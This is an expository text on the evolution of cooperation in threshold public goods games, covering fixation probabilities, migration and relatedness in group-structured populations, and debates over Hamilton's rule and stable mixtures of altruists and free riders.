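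Pacheco and colleagues then added a threshold of five contributors, with a benefit that keeps growing above it. In an infinite population, this game has a barrier and no stable mixture. In a population of ten, contributors are always at a disadvantage. In a population of 20, they have an advantage only when they make up about half (8 to 11 individuals, by the payoff equations), which creates a stable mixture. Pacheco and colleagues describe this mixture as gone by a population of 40, but by their equations it persists until the population reaches 55. In a population of 40, for example, a lone free rider earns 10.8c, while the 39 contributors average 10.7c. At the lower benefit of b = 8c, an infinite population has both a barrier and a stable mixture. By the same equations, so does any finite population of 25 or more, while smaller ones have neither.

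Souza and colleagues instead varied group size, in a game where contributors split the cost. They used a population of 50 and a threshold of five contributors, and set the benefit b at 25 times each contributor's share of the cost when exactly five contribute. With groups of ten, contributors have an advantage when there are 11 to 36 of them in the population. The range falls to 6 to 18 with groups of 20 and to 5 to 7 with groups of 40. Part of this change would occur in a population of any size, because a larger group with the same threshold needs a smaller share of contributors. But with groups of 40 in a very large population, contributors would have an advantage at any share from about 4 to 24 per cent, compared with 10 to 14 per cent here. Souza and colleagues suggest that the spite effect should be strongest when a whole community builds its own church, as among the Amish. They note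 that such communities often enforce participation, which their model leaves out.

The disadvantage of helping rivals depends on who competes with whom. It is severe when groups of 40 form within a population of 50 animals that compete only among themselves, but much smaller when those 50 animals are part of a larger population in which many groups exchange migrants.

### Crossing the barrier by chance

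If the threshold is two or more, a lone contributor is at a disadvantage of exactly c in a population of any size. The pivot probability q(i) is zero until the population contains at least M contributors, because no group can reach the threshold with fewer. Contributors can still spread from a single mutant, but only if chance raises their number to the barrier.

To work out how likely that is, a model has to specify how strategies replace one another. Both papers use an imitation process. At each step, two individuals are picked at random, and the first copies the second with probability

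$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_2-\pi_1)}},$$

where π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> are the average payoffs of their strategies. The parameter β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at high β the individual nearly always adopts the better strategy and keeps its own if that is better. Without mutation, the process stops only when everyone has the same strategy, which is fixation. Another common choice is the Moran process, a birth-death process in which one individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. If fitness is e<sup>βπ</sup>, where π is the average payoff, the two processes have the same fixation probabilities.

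Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive the fixation probability step by step. When there are i contributors, the chance of losing one divided by the chance of gaining one is e<sup>−βg(i)</sup>. Let φ<sub>i</sub> be the probability that i contributors eventually take over. Since φ<sub>i</sub> must equal its own expected value after the next step,

$$\varphi_{i+1}-\varphi_i=e^{-\beta g(i)}\,(\varphi_i-\varphi_{i-1}).$$

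Each difference is thus a multiple of the one before it, and all Z differences must add up to 1, because φ<sub>0</sub> = 0 and φ<sub>Z</sub> = 1. Solving for φ<sub>1</sub> gives the probability that a single contributor takes over:

$$\rho_C=\left[1+\sum_{n=1}^{Z-1}\exp\left(-\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n}g(i)\right)\right]^{-1}.$$

At β = 0, every term in the outer sum is 1, so ρ<sub>C</sub> = 1/Z. This is the usual benchmark because selection favors a mutant whose fixation probability exceeds 1/Z.

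In a population of Z = 20, suppose groups of five need three contributors to produce a benefit of b = 10 for each member, and contributing costs c = 1. Contributors then tend to decline when the population has four or fewer of them and to increase when it has between five and 15.

| Intensity of selection β | Chance that one contributor takes over |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.1% |
| 0.2 | 7.5% |
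| 0.5 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.6% |

Mild selection helps contributors, because luck often gets them past the barrier and selection then favours them over a wide range. Stronger selection usually removes them before they reach it. Wu and colleagues proved that, in any two-strategy game under the exponential Moran process, the fixation probability can rise and then fall as selection intensifies but can't fall and then rise. A strategy that benefits from weak selection may therefore fail under strong selection, while one that is certain to take over under very strong selection is at least as likely to take over as a neutral mutant at any lower intensity.

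Contributors are much less likely to cross the barrier in larger populations. At β = 1, a single contributor takes over about once in 61 attempts when Z is 20, but only about once in 280,000 when Z is 100. The barrier is at a similar share of the population in both cases, but getting past it takes 17 contributors in the larger population instead of five, and selection opposes every step. So although small populations are worse for contributors' average payoffs, they make it easier for contributors to get past the barrier by chance.

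### Conditions under weak selection

When β is very small, the exponentials in the fixation formula become straight lines, and simple conditions on the payoffs replace the long sum. The conditions for large populations are due to Shun Kurokawa and Yasuo Ihara, who published them in 2009. Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, gave the exact versions for any population size. Applied to the threshold game, they imply that a single contributor is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if

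$$\frac{c}{b}<\frac{2(N-M+1)}{N(N+1)}\cdot\frac{Z-N}{Z-1}.$$

The second factor is the spite effect again. The first factor shrinks as the threshold rises because the fixation formula gives the most weight to payoffs early in an invasion. The gain at i contributors enters every running total from n = i to n = Z−1, so it counts Z−i times. With a higher threshold, the stretch where contributing is profitable comes later in the invasion, when gains count fewer times.

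Whether contributors replace free riders more easily than free riders replace contributors is a separate matter. Writing ρ<sub>F</sub> for the probability that a single free rider takes over a population of contributors, the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{\rho_C}{\rho_F}=\exp\left(\beta\sum_{i=1}^{Z-1}g(i)\right)=\exp\left(\beta\left[\frac{b(Z-N)}{N}-c(Z-1)\right]\right).$$

Contributors have the better chance if c/b is below (Z−N)/(N(Z−1)), whatever the threshold. Gokhale and Traulsen show that this comparison holds at any intensity of selection in their version of the Moran process. It is the same condition that Wang and colleagues found for general returns. For groups of five in a very large population:

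| Threshold M | One contributor beats a neutral mutant if c/b is below | Contributors take over more easily than free riders if c/b is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.2 |

In a population of 20, all these limits fall by about a fifth. A value of c/b can be within the limit in one column but not the other. If four of five must contribute and c/b is 0.15, a single contributor is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant, but a single free rider among contributors is even less likely to. If only two must contribute and c/b is 0.25, a single contributor and a single free rider are each more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, and the free rider is the more likely of the two.

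For two-player games with a barrier, the neutral comparison reduces to the "one-third rule", under which a mutant strategy beats the neutral benchmark if its barrier lies below a share of one third. In a pair that needs both members to contribute, for example, the barrier is at c/b, and the condition above becomes c/b < 1/3. Gokhale and Traulsen found no such link to the equilibria in larger groups. At the highest cost ratio that meets the condition, the barrier is at 24 per cent when three of five members must contribute and at 51 per cent when all five must.

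These results are less favourable to rare altruists than they may sound. They compare a small probability with 1/Z, which is also tiny in a large population, and they require βZ to be small. Traulsen and Hauert note that when βZ is large, a strategy at a disadvantage when rare has no significant chance of taking over, as the replicator dynamics predict. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004) applies the comparison with 1/Z to repeated games, and reports that a lone cooperator who reciprocates can have a better chance of taking over a population of defectors than the 1/Z chance of a neutral mutant.

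### How long a mixture lasts

Without mutation, chance eventually eliminates one type from a stable mixture in a finite population, but selection can delay this for a very long time. Traulsen and Hauert report that the average time to fixation in such games grows exponentially with both population size and the intensity of selection, and that individual times vary widely.

In the volunteer's dilemma, the time until one type is lost grows quickly with population size. With N = 5, b = 5, c = 1 and β = 1, the mixture in a population of 20 has five or six contributors. Starting from six, the population takes about 79,000 steps of the imitation process to lose one type, compared with about 470 if payoffs have no effect. A population of 30 takes about 19 million steps, so its mixture is permanent for most biological purposes.

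A low fixation probability can therefore give a misleading picture of an invasion. In the same population of 20, a single contributor has a 94 per cent chance of spreading to the mixture, and its descendants usually persist for thousands of generations. Yet its chance of eventually taking over is only 1.1 per cent, which is lower than a neutral mutant's.

Long waits also limit the use of fixation probabilities to predict how common contributors will be, because that method assumes each mutant takes over or disappears before the next one arises. In the population of 30, this would require mutations to be rarer than one in 19 million steps. If mutations are more frequent, Wu and colleagues recommend using the average abundance of each strategy instead, since mutation then keeps both types present.

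A mutant that always has an advantage can still be slow to take over. In the Moran process, a neutral mutant that takes over needs Z(Z−1) steps on average, where Z is the population size, or 380 steps in a population of 20. Wu and colleagues found that under weak selection, a mutant whose advantage shrinks as it spreads takes slightly longer than a neutral one, and the delay is greater in games with more players.

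How easily a population regains lost contributors depends on the threshold. When one contributor is enough, the next mutant will probably restore the mixture. When three of five group members must contribute, with b = 10, c = 1 and β = 1, a population of 100 would need hundreds of thousands of mutants on average before one took over, even though contributors do well once they are common.

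## Groups containing relatives: when rare altruists invade

When groups form at random and the task needs at least two contributors, rare contributors lose c because a mutant's offspring scatter and each is alone among free riders. If offspring tend to stay together, several descendants of one mutant can be in the same group. That group can reach the threshold while contributors are still a negligible share of the population, so contributors don't need luck to raise their frequency in the whole population past an invasion barrier.

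### One generation at a time

Schonmann and colleagues model a very large number of groups, each with N members that reproduce asexually. An individual's fitness is 1 plus δ times its payoff, where δ is the strength of selection. Each generation has three steps:

1. Groups reproduce. Every new group descends from one old group, and an old group's chance of being the parent is proportional to the average fitness of its members.
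2. Members reproduce within groups. Each of the N members of a new group descends from one member of the parent group, with a probability proportional to that member's fitness.
3. A fraction μ of all individuals leave their groups and fill the vacancies at random.

In a group of five with three hunters, where M = 3, b = 4, c = 1 and δ = 0.1, each hunter earns 3 and has a fitness of 1.3, while each free rider earns 4 and has a fitness of 1.4. The group's average fitness is 1.34, so it leaves 34 per cent more descendant groups than a group without hunters. Free riders reproduce faster, so the expected share of hunters in those descendant groups falls from 60 to 58.2 per cent, but the expected total number of hunters rises from 3 to 3.9 because there are more groups. The two steps together give every individual an expected number of offspring proportional to its own fitness.

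Migration then breaks up the clusters. When altruists are rare, a migrating altruist almost always joins a group made up entirely of free riders. If everyone migrates (μ = 1), groups form at random and the model reduces to the earlier one.

A lone mutant has a fitness below 1, so altruists at first decline on average even when they will later spread. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2011), in *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration*, showed that if the mutant's descendants survive the first few generations, the proportions who are the only altruist in their group, who live with one other altruist, and so on become constant. Their number then multiplies each generation by a constant factor, the average fitness of altruists in this distribution. Altruists can invade if this factor is above 1. Even then a single mutant's lineage may die out by chance, but it has a real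 chance of growing. If the factor is below 1, a group made up entirely of altruists may grow for a while, but migration breaks it up and its descendants eventually disappear.

This result holds for any strength of selection, but finding the pattern usually takes a computer. The pattern is much easier to find when selection is weak, because migration and chance then rearrange individuals much faster than selection does. It therefore depends only on N and μ, and the payoffs affect only whether altruists do well in it.

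### How low migration creates relatives

Two members of a group count as kin here if their lines of descent, traced backwards, meet in a common ancestor before either line reaches a migrant. Relatedness R is the probability that an individual and a randomly chosen companion are kin.

For two members to be kin, neither can be a migrant, which has probability (1−μ)². They then either have the same parent, with probability 1/N, or have different parents who were themselves kin. Once relatedness has stopped changing,

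$$R=(1-\mu)^2\left[\frac{1}{N}+\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)R\right],$$

and solving for R gives

$$R=\frac{(1-\mu)^2}{N-(N-1)(1-\mu)^2}\approx\frac{1}{1+2\mu N}.$$

The approximation works when μ is small. Each group receives μN migrants per generation. One migrant gives a relatedness of about 33 per cent, five give 9 per cent and ten give 5 per cent. Sewall Wright had found the same formula for a population living on many islands.

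### The rule for invasion

Let K be the number of an altruist's kin in its group, including itself. While altruists are rare, the only other altruists in the group are its kin, so the group succeeds if K is at least M. The altruist pays c in any case, so its average payoff is b·Pr(K ≥ M) − c. Nearly all free riders live in groups without altruists and earn nothing. Under weak selection, rare altruists therefore invade if

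$$\Pr(K\ge M)>\frac{c}{b}.$$

In random groups, contributors spread when their chance of being pivotal exceeds c/b. In groups of relatives, rare contributors need only a large enough chance that their group succeeds, because invasion depends on how they do compared with the free riders in the rest of the population. For example, an altruist with ten kin in a group that needs four contributors isn't pivotal and would do better by free riding, but it still gets b while free riders elsewhere get nothing.

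The rule omits the benefit to free riders in the altruists' own groups because so few free riders live there. That benefit affects the outcome only when selection is strong. Under the rule, being grouped with relatives can't help contributors whose individual benefit b is smaller than c, even if the group as a whole gains, because a probability can't exceed 1. In a group made up entirely of kin, every member would still lose c−b.

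To find the distribution of K, Schonmann and colleagues follow an individual's line of descent forwards through the generations. With probability μ the next individual in the line is a migrant, and K drops to 1. Otherwise each of its N−1 companions is kin with probability (1−μ)K/N, because a companion is kin only if it is not a migrant and its parent was among the K kin of the previous generation. Repeating this step many times gives the long-run distribution.

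For groups of 20 with M = 4, b = 10 and c = 1, altruists break even at a migration rate of about 31 per cent, or six migrants per group per generation. At that rate, about 56 per cent of altruists have no kin in their group. Relatedness is 4.4 per cent, so the average altruist has less than one relative among the 19 other members. Only one in ten altruists is in a group with at least four altruists, but each of those receives a benefit of 10, so the average benefit across all altruists equals the cost of 1.

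### Comparison with Hamilton's rule

William Hamilton proposed in 1964 that an altruistic gene spreads if relatedness times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the actor. For a linear game this follows directly from the model. Suppose each altruist pays c and its companions share a benefit of b equally. An altruist then receives b times the fraction of its companions that are altruists, which is R on average. Its expected payoff is bR − c, so rare altruists invade if

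$$R>\frac{c}{b}.$$

In the version of the linear game used earlier, a contributor also keeps a share b/N of what it produces. This replaces R with R + (1−R)/N, which makes the condition slightly easier to meet but matters little in large groups.

The table gives the relatedness that rare altruists need to invade when groups have 20 members and c = 1. Schonmann and colleagues computed the values for the threshold game under weak selection. The values for the linear game assume that contributors keep a share.

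| Benefit b | Threshold M = 4 | Threshold M = 8 | Linear game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.1% | 19.4% | 15.8% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 13.7% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 7.5% | none needed |
| 100 | 1.2% | 6.1% | none needed |

At b = 5, altruists in a threshold game that requires four contributors can invade with less than half the relatedness they need in the linear game. The comparison somewhat favours the threshold game, because four contributors produce the full benefit there, while the linear game needs all 20. Even so, with a threshold of eight, altruists need more relatedness than in the linear game. At b = 50 or 100, a contributor in the linear game recovers its cost from its own share of the benefit it produces, so altruists can invade randomly formed groups. In the threshold game, rare altruists always need some relatives in their group to invade.

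Schonmann and colleagues argue that a focus on linear games led biologists to underestimate how much migration altruism can withstand. In large groups with b = 2c, the linear game requires a relatedness above one half, which means less than one migrant per two groups per generation. They cite a review and a recent textbook that treat such near-isolation as a general requirement for group selection. Their threshold results don't support that requirement, although benefit-to-cost ratios as high as 50 or 100 are hard to justify for a single hunt. They have in mind instead tasks that a group repeats many times, with altruists giving up early if too few others take part.

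### Why average relatedness isn't enough

In the linear game every additional altruist adds the same benefit, so only the average number of kin matters. In a threshold game it also matters how kin are distributed across groups. For example, two populations can both have groups of 21, a threshold of four altruists and a relatedness of 10 per cent. In the first, every altruist has exactly two kin among its 20 companions, so its group has three altruists and misses the threshold. In the second, nine in ten altruists have no kin in their group, and one in ten lives in a group made up entirely of kin. A tenth of altruists therefore receive b, and altruists invade if b is more than ten times c.

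In a 1988 study of cooperation in repeated group tasks, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson assumed that each companion of a rare cooperator is also a cooperator with probability R, independently of the others. The number of cooperators then follows a binomial distribution, and in large groups the fraction of cooperators is close to R in nearly every group that contains a cooperator. They concluded that relatedness would do little to help cooperators in large groups.

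But kin aren't independent of one another. If one companion turns out to be kin, the individual's line of descent has probably been in the group for some time, so other companions are more likely to be kin too. The size of this effect follows from tracing several lines backwards together. Suppose there are j lines in a large group with a low migration rate. In each generation, some pair of lines meets in a common parent with probability of about j(j−1)/(2N), and one of the lines reaches a migrant with probability of about jμ. The chance that a meeting comes first is therefore

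$$\frac{j(j-1)/(2N)}{j(j-1)/(2N)+j\mu}=\frac{j-1}{j-1+2\mu N}.$$

With two lines this is 1/(1+2μN), the formula for R. If relatedness is 10 per cent, 2μN is 9 and the first companion is kin with probability 1/10. If the first is kin, the second is kin with probability 2/11 (18 per cent), and if both are kin, the third is kin with probability 3/12 (25 per cent). All three companions are therefore kin about 4.5 times in 1,000, compared with once in 1,000 if each were kin independently of the others.

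Multiplying these probabilities gives the moments of a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. In large groups, the probability that more than a fraction y of an altruist's group is its kin is

$$\Pr\left(\frac{K}{N}>y\right)=(1-y)^{1/R-1}.$$

This tail falls off much more slowly than a binomial distribution's. At a relatedness of 10 per cent, the standard deviation of the fraction of kin is about 9 percentage points in any large group. If each member were kin independently of the others, it would be 3 points in groups of 100 and less than 1 in groups of 1,000.

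Boyd later corrected the error in work with Schonmann. In *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions* (2019), they write that the independence assumption underestimates the chance that cooperators increase when rare, "sometimes badly".

### A formula for large groups

Setting y = M/N in the beta tail turns the invasion rule into a formula. Altruists break even when

$$\left(1-\frac{M}{N}\right)^{1/R-1}=\frac{c}{b}.$$

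If a fifth of the group must contribute and c/b = 0.1, the exponent is ln 0.1/ln 0.8, or 10.3. Adding 1 gives 1/R = 11.3, so altruists need a relatedness of at least 8.8 per cent to invade. Under independent sampling, a large group would have a realistic chance of reaching the threshold only if R were at least 20 per cent, however large the benefit.

Under the formula, the outcome also depends strongly on the threshold. At a relatedness of 10 per cent, b must be at least 2.6 times c if a tenth of the group has to contribute, 7.5 times c for a fifth, 512 times c for half and nearly 13,000 times c for 65 per cent. Background relatedness can therefore start cooperation in a large group only if a fairly small share of the group has to contribute.

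In small groups the formula asks for too much relatedness. The next table compares it with the exact values and with independent sampling, for groups of 20 with c = 1:

| Threshold M | Benefit b | Exact critical R | Independent sampling | Large-group formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 7.1% | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 10 | 4.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 100 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| 8 | 5 | 19.4% | 25.9% | 24.1% |
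| 8 | 10 | 13.7% | 21.8% | 18.2% |
| 8 | 100 | 6.1% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

For M = 4, independent sampling is closer to the exact values than the large-group formula is, because the formula treats one individual as negligible when the altruist itself is a quarter of the required number. For M = 8, the formula does better but is still fairly inaccurate.

Much of the formula's error comes from converting migration into relatedness. With M = 4 and b = 10, the formula gives a highest tolerable migration rate of 26 per cent, close to the exact value of 31. But 1/(1+2μN) overstates relatedness at rates this high, giving 8.8 per cent at a migration rate of 26 per cent, where the exact value is 5.8. Boyd and Schonmann show that the beta curve follows the exact distribution reasonably well even in groups of ten with a migration rate of 25 per cent. But a good overall fit doesn't guarantee an accurate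 critical relatedness, which depends on the tail.

When M is much smaller than N, Schonmann and colleagues simplify the result further, and the highest tolerable migration rate becomes

$$\mu\approx\frac{\ln(b/c)}{2M}.$$

For M = 4 and b = 10 this is 29 per cent. The formula no longer depends on group size, so if a larger group needs the same number of contributors, altruists can withstand about the same migration rate, even though average relatedness is lower.

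### When relatives crowd each other out

In the model so far, a successful group founds new groups anywhere in the population, so altruists don't take places from their own kin in particular. In 1992, Peter Taylor analysed a different life cycle, in which each group has a fixed number of adult places and most young stay in their home group to compete for them. An altruist's help lets its group produce more young, but the extra young compete mainly with one another.

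Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, work out how altruism affects fitness in Taylor's model. Local competition completely cancels the benefit b. The altruist loses c, and the group as a whole, including the altruist, gains only c, divided equally among its members. Altruists therefore decline at any relatedness below 1. Low migration brings relatives together but also makes them compete with each other, which removes the advantage of being grouped with relatives.

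Real groups can often grow somewhat, so Schonmann and Boyd built a model between these extremes. Groups tend towards a usual size, and a group that exceeds it reproduces less. The strength of this local regulation is ℓ. With ℓ = 0.5, members of a group that is 10 per cent too large have 5 per cent fewer offspring. When migration is low, the effect of crowding depends on a single factor:

$$Q\approx-\frac{1}{1+2\mu/\ell}.$$

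If migration is strong compared with local regulation, the extra offspring of a cooperative group leave before they crowd it, and Q is close to 0. If it is weak, they stay and compete with their relatives, and Q approaches −1. For the threshold game, Schonmann and Boyd's general condition becomes

$$\Pr(K\ge M)>\frac{c}{b}\cdot\frac{1+QR}{1+Q}.$$

At Q = 0, this reduces to the earlier rule. As Q approaches −1, the right-hand side grows without limit, so no benefit is large enough for rare altruists to invade.

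In groups of 90 that need 18 contributors, a migration rate of 5 per cent gives a relatedness of about 10 per cent. Without crowding, altruists invade if b exceeds 7.5c. With weak local regulation (ℓ = 0.05), Q is −0.33 and b must exceed 10.8c. With ℓ = 0.5, Q is −0.83 and b must exceed 41c. A biologist who knew the relatedness and payoffs but not how crowding affects reproduction could therefore misjudge the benefit needed for invasion by a factor of more than five.

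Schonmann and Boyd tested the theory by simulating a million groups for 1,100 generations. In a threshold game with groups of about 80 that started with 10 per cent contributors, the theory predicted a final share of 28.3 per cent contributors, and the simulation gave the same figure. With groups of about 20, the predicted share was 36.6 per cent and the simulated share was 39.7 per cent.

Group size is fixed in both Taylor's model and the original model of Schonmann and colleagues, so past help can't make a group larger and Q is 0. In Taylor's model local competition cancels b, but in the Schonmann model a successful group founds new groups anywhere in the population, so its members keep the benefit. That advantage shrinks if the new groups mostly replace their neighbours. In *The cancellation effect at the group level*, Akdeniz and van Veelen placed groups in a ring and compared letting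 a new group replace only a neighbouring group with letting it replace any group. Cooperative groups tend to have cooperative neighbours, so they mostly competed with one another when only neighbours could be replaced. With more than three groups, cooperation always needed a higher ratio of benefit to cost under that rule. They warn that field estimates based on genetic differences between groups usually assume population-wide competition, and so may make conditions look more favourable to cooperation than they are.

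### Does Hamilton's rule cover the threshold game?

Biologists agree about the linear game but disagree about whether Hamilton's rule applies to games like this one, where the effect of an altruist depends on how many others there are. Hamilton's method, called inclusive fitness, adds an individual's effects on its relatives to its effects on itself. In 2009, Matthijs van Veelen used a three-player threshold game to argue that this method can give the wrong answer. Andy Gardner, Stuart West and Geoff Wild replied in 2011 that Hamilton's rule always holds if cost and benefit are suitably defined.

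Altruists can fare differently in the two populations, even though both have groups of 21 and a relatedness of 10 per cent. Suppose b = 12, c = 1 and the threshold is four. In the first population, altruists die out because they live in threes and so never reach the threshold. In the second, a tenth of them live in all-altruist groups, so altruists earn 0.1 × 12 − 1 = 0.2 on average and invade.

One way to measure cost and benefit is to ask what would change if a single altruist stopped contributing. In both populations that altruist would save 1 and nobody else would be affected, because groups of three altruists fail anyway and groups of 21 would still succeed with 20. The cost is therefore 1 and the benefit 0, so Hamilton's rule predicts that altruists decline in both populations, which is wrong for the second. Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, says this sort of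 failure can occur when costs and benefits are defined by what would have happened otherwise.

Gardner, West and Wild use regression instead. They fit a straight-line relation between an individual's fitness, its own type and the share of altruists among its companions, using the whole population. The slope for its own type gives the cost, and the slope for its companions gives the benefit. While altruists are rare, this produces:

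| Population | Regression cost | Regression benefit | R × benefit − cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists in threes | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Nine in ten alone, one in ten in all-altruist groups | 0.6 | 8 | +0.2 |

The rule now gives the right answer in both cases, and it always will. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* makes this case for the regression version, noting that it does not assume that effects add up. Gardner, West and Wild value this version because it provides one law for how natural selection shapes social behaviour, in any species and under any payoff rule.

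The critics accept the mathematics but doubt that it explains much. The regression benefit is 8 in one population and 0 in the other, even though the payoffs are the same, because it depends on how altruists are grouped. Boyd and Schonmann point out that calculating these values requires the full distribution of altruists over groups, and anyone who has that distribution can use Pr(K ≥ M) directly. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, adds that the regression requires each individual's number of offspring, so the change in the altruists' share is known before anyone applies the rule.

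The regression cost is also hard to interpret as an effect of behaviour. In the second population it is 0.6, although any altruist would save exactly 1 by stopping. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, found a similar mismatch between the regression cost and the result of a hypothetical experiment on a social action.

In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) shows that regression yields a separate Hamilton-type rule for every statistical model of fitness that includes at least a constant and a straight-line term. All of these rules are always true, so that can't be a reason to prefer the one based on a straight line. He recommends choosing the model that fits how fitness actually depends on behaviour. A sign of a good choice is that the costs and benefits stay constant when the make-up of the population changes. In the threshold game,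 b and c in the invasion rule stay constant, but the costs and benefits in the straight-line rule do not.

In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Birch (2017) accepts that the criticisms undermine the regression rule as a tool for prediction but defends it as a framework for organizing research. Boyd recalls sitting next to Hamilton at a conference in 1982, when population geneticists were attacking the rule. Hamilton said he was quite happy if it held only for weak selection and additive effects.

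A common shortcut replaces the regression slopes with derivatives, the slopes of the fitness curve at a single point. This works if the share of altruists hardly varies between the groups they live in. But the beta distribution shows that this share varies widely even when groups are very large and selection is weak. Schonmann and colleagues found that the shortcut gives badly wrong conditions for invasion in repeated group tasks.

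In this model, the argument over whether altruists spread by kin selection or group selection is mostly about emphasis. Altruists do worse than free riders in every mixed group and spread only because groups with enough of them leave more descendant groups, which is group selection. The altruists in those groups are together because they descend from a recent common ancestor, which is kin selection. Schonmann and colleagues use both views, following groups when selection is strong and lines of descent when it is weak. They still distinguish the two, since kin selection can also occur in populations without distinct groups. Once altruists are common, many in the same group are no longer close kin, so the invasion rule can't predict whether altruists will take over or settle at a stable share.

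## After invasion: stable mixture or takeover

As altruists spread through groups of relatives, more free riders benefit from successful hunts, so the altruists' advantage can disappear before they take over. In *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele*, Schonmann, Vicente and Boyd (2019) worked out what happens at every share x of altruists, assuming weak selection in the same model of groups linked by migration.

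If everyone migrates, groups form at random, and a rare contributor loses c in any task that needs at least two contributors. If almost nobody migrates, all members of a group descend from one ancestor, so each group contains only contributors or only free riders. Contributors earn b−c and free riders earn nothing, whatever the value of x, so contributors take over.

Two critical migration rates lie between these extremes. Above the higher rate, rare altruists can't invade. Below the lower rate, they invade and eliminate the free riders. At rates in between, they invade and then form a stable mixture with the free riders. The two rates can coincide, leaving no range that produces a mixture. The same argument applies to any behaviour that harms an isolated individual but is beneficial when the whole group adopts it.

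### The equation for the equilibrium share

Under weak selection, x changes so slowly that we can hold it fixed, find how contributors are spread across groups, and then compare payoffs.

Let f<sub>k</sub> be the fraction of groups with exactly k contributors. A member of a new group comes from the parent group with probability 1−μ and from the population at large with probability μ. If the parent group had j contributors, each new member is therefore a contributor with probability s<sub>j</sub>, and the fractions stop changing when

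$$f_k=\sum_{j=0}^{N}f_j\binom{N}{k}s_j^{\,k}(1-s_j)^{N-k},\qquad s_j=(1-\mu)\frac{j}{N}+\mu x .$$

Groups with many contributors contain more of the population's contributors, so a randomly chosen contributor lives in a group with k of them with probability kf<sub>k</sub>/(Nx). For a free rider the probability is (N−k)f<sub>k</sub>/(N(1−x)). The chances that a contributor and a free rider belong to a successful group are therefore

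$$P_C(x)=\sum_{k=M}^{N}\frac{k f_k}{Nx},\qquad P_F(x)=\sum_{k=M}^{N}\frac{(N-k)f_k}{N(1-x)} .$$

Contributors earn bP<sub>C</sub> − c on average and free riders earn bP<sub>F</sub>. The gain function is the difference, and the population is in equilibrium when

$$P_C(x)-P_F(x)=\frac{c}{b}.$$

The equilibrium is stable if the left-hand side falls as x rises through the equilibrium value. When everyone migrates, the left-hand side is the probability of being pivotal, as in random groups. When contributors are rare, P<sub>F</sub> is close to zero and P<sub>C</sub> is the chance that an altruist has enough kin, which recovers the invasion rule.

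In the linear game this calculation leaves no room for a stable mixture. A contributor's companion is kin with probability R and therefore also a contributor. Otherwise it is a contributor with probability x. The expected share of contributors among a contributor's companions is therefore R + (1−R)x, while for a free rider it is (1−R)x. The difference is R at every x. Because each contribution adds the same benefit, only this difference matters, and the gain function is

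$$g(x)=b\left[R+\frac{1-R}{N}\right]-c .$$

The share x has dropped out, so contributors have the same advantage or disadvantage whether they are rare or common. They either fail to invade or take over, and a single level of relatedness separates the two outcomes. Stable mixtures are common in nature, and in 2007 Ross-Gillespie and colleagues explained them by strong selection. Schonmann and colleagues found that weak selection is enough if benefits are nonlinear.

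### How much relatedness each outcome needs

Whether altruists take over depends on whether they can resist free riders once they are common. A rare free rider lives among contributors, and the only other free riders in its group are its own kin. If K is the number of these kin, including itself, the group still succeeds as long as K is at most N−M. Contributors elsewhere earn b−c, so they resist free riders if

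$$\Pr(K>N-M)>\frac{c}{b}.$$

Free riders that live with relatives can thus ruin their own groups, and relatedness protects established contributors for that reason.

Schonmann and colleagues calculated the critical levels of relatedness for several threshold games with c = 1. They allowed free riders and contributors to receive different benefits, as can happen when a group repeats a task. In all these games, altruists that start out rare take over once relatedness is high enough for them both to invade and to resist free riders.

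| N | M | Benefit to contributors | Benefit to free riders | Rare altruists invade above | Common altruists resist above | Altruists take over above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 32.6% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| 10 | 4 | 11 | 20 | 8.95% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| 10 | 4 | 101 | 200 | 2.9% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| 30 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 33.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| 30 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 11.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% |
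| 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 64.2% | 22.1% | 64.2% |
| 10 | 8 | 11 | 20 | 31.0% | 22.1% | 31.0% |
| 10 | 8 | 101 | 200 | 16.1% | 22.1% | 22.1% |

When four of ten members must contribute and everyone in a successful group receives a benefit of 2, altruists can invade at a relatedness of 32.6 per cent, which corresponds to about 0.9 migrants per group per generation. To eliminate free riders, they need a relatedness of 57.2 per cent, or about one migrant per group every three generations. With larger benefits of 11 and 20, altruists can invade with about three migrants per group per generation, but they still need a relatedness of 57.2 per cent to eliminate free riders.

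The takeover level stays the same only because of how the benefits were chosen. A rare free rider gains if its benefit times Pr(K ≤ N−M) exceeds the contributors' net payoff. That net payoff is 1 when contributors and free riders both receive 2, and 10 when contributors receive 11 and free riders 20, so in both cases a free rider gains only if the probability exceeds one half. If free riders received 11 instead of 20, the probability would have to exceed 10/11, and contributors could resist them at much lower relatedness. In very large groups where a third of the members must contribute, the takeover level would then fall from 61 to 31 per cent.

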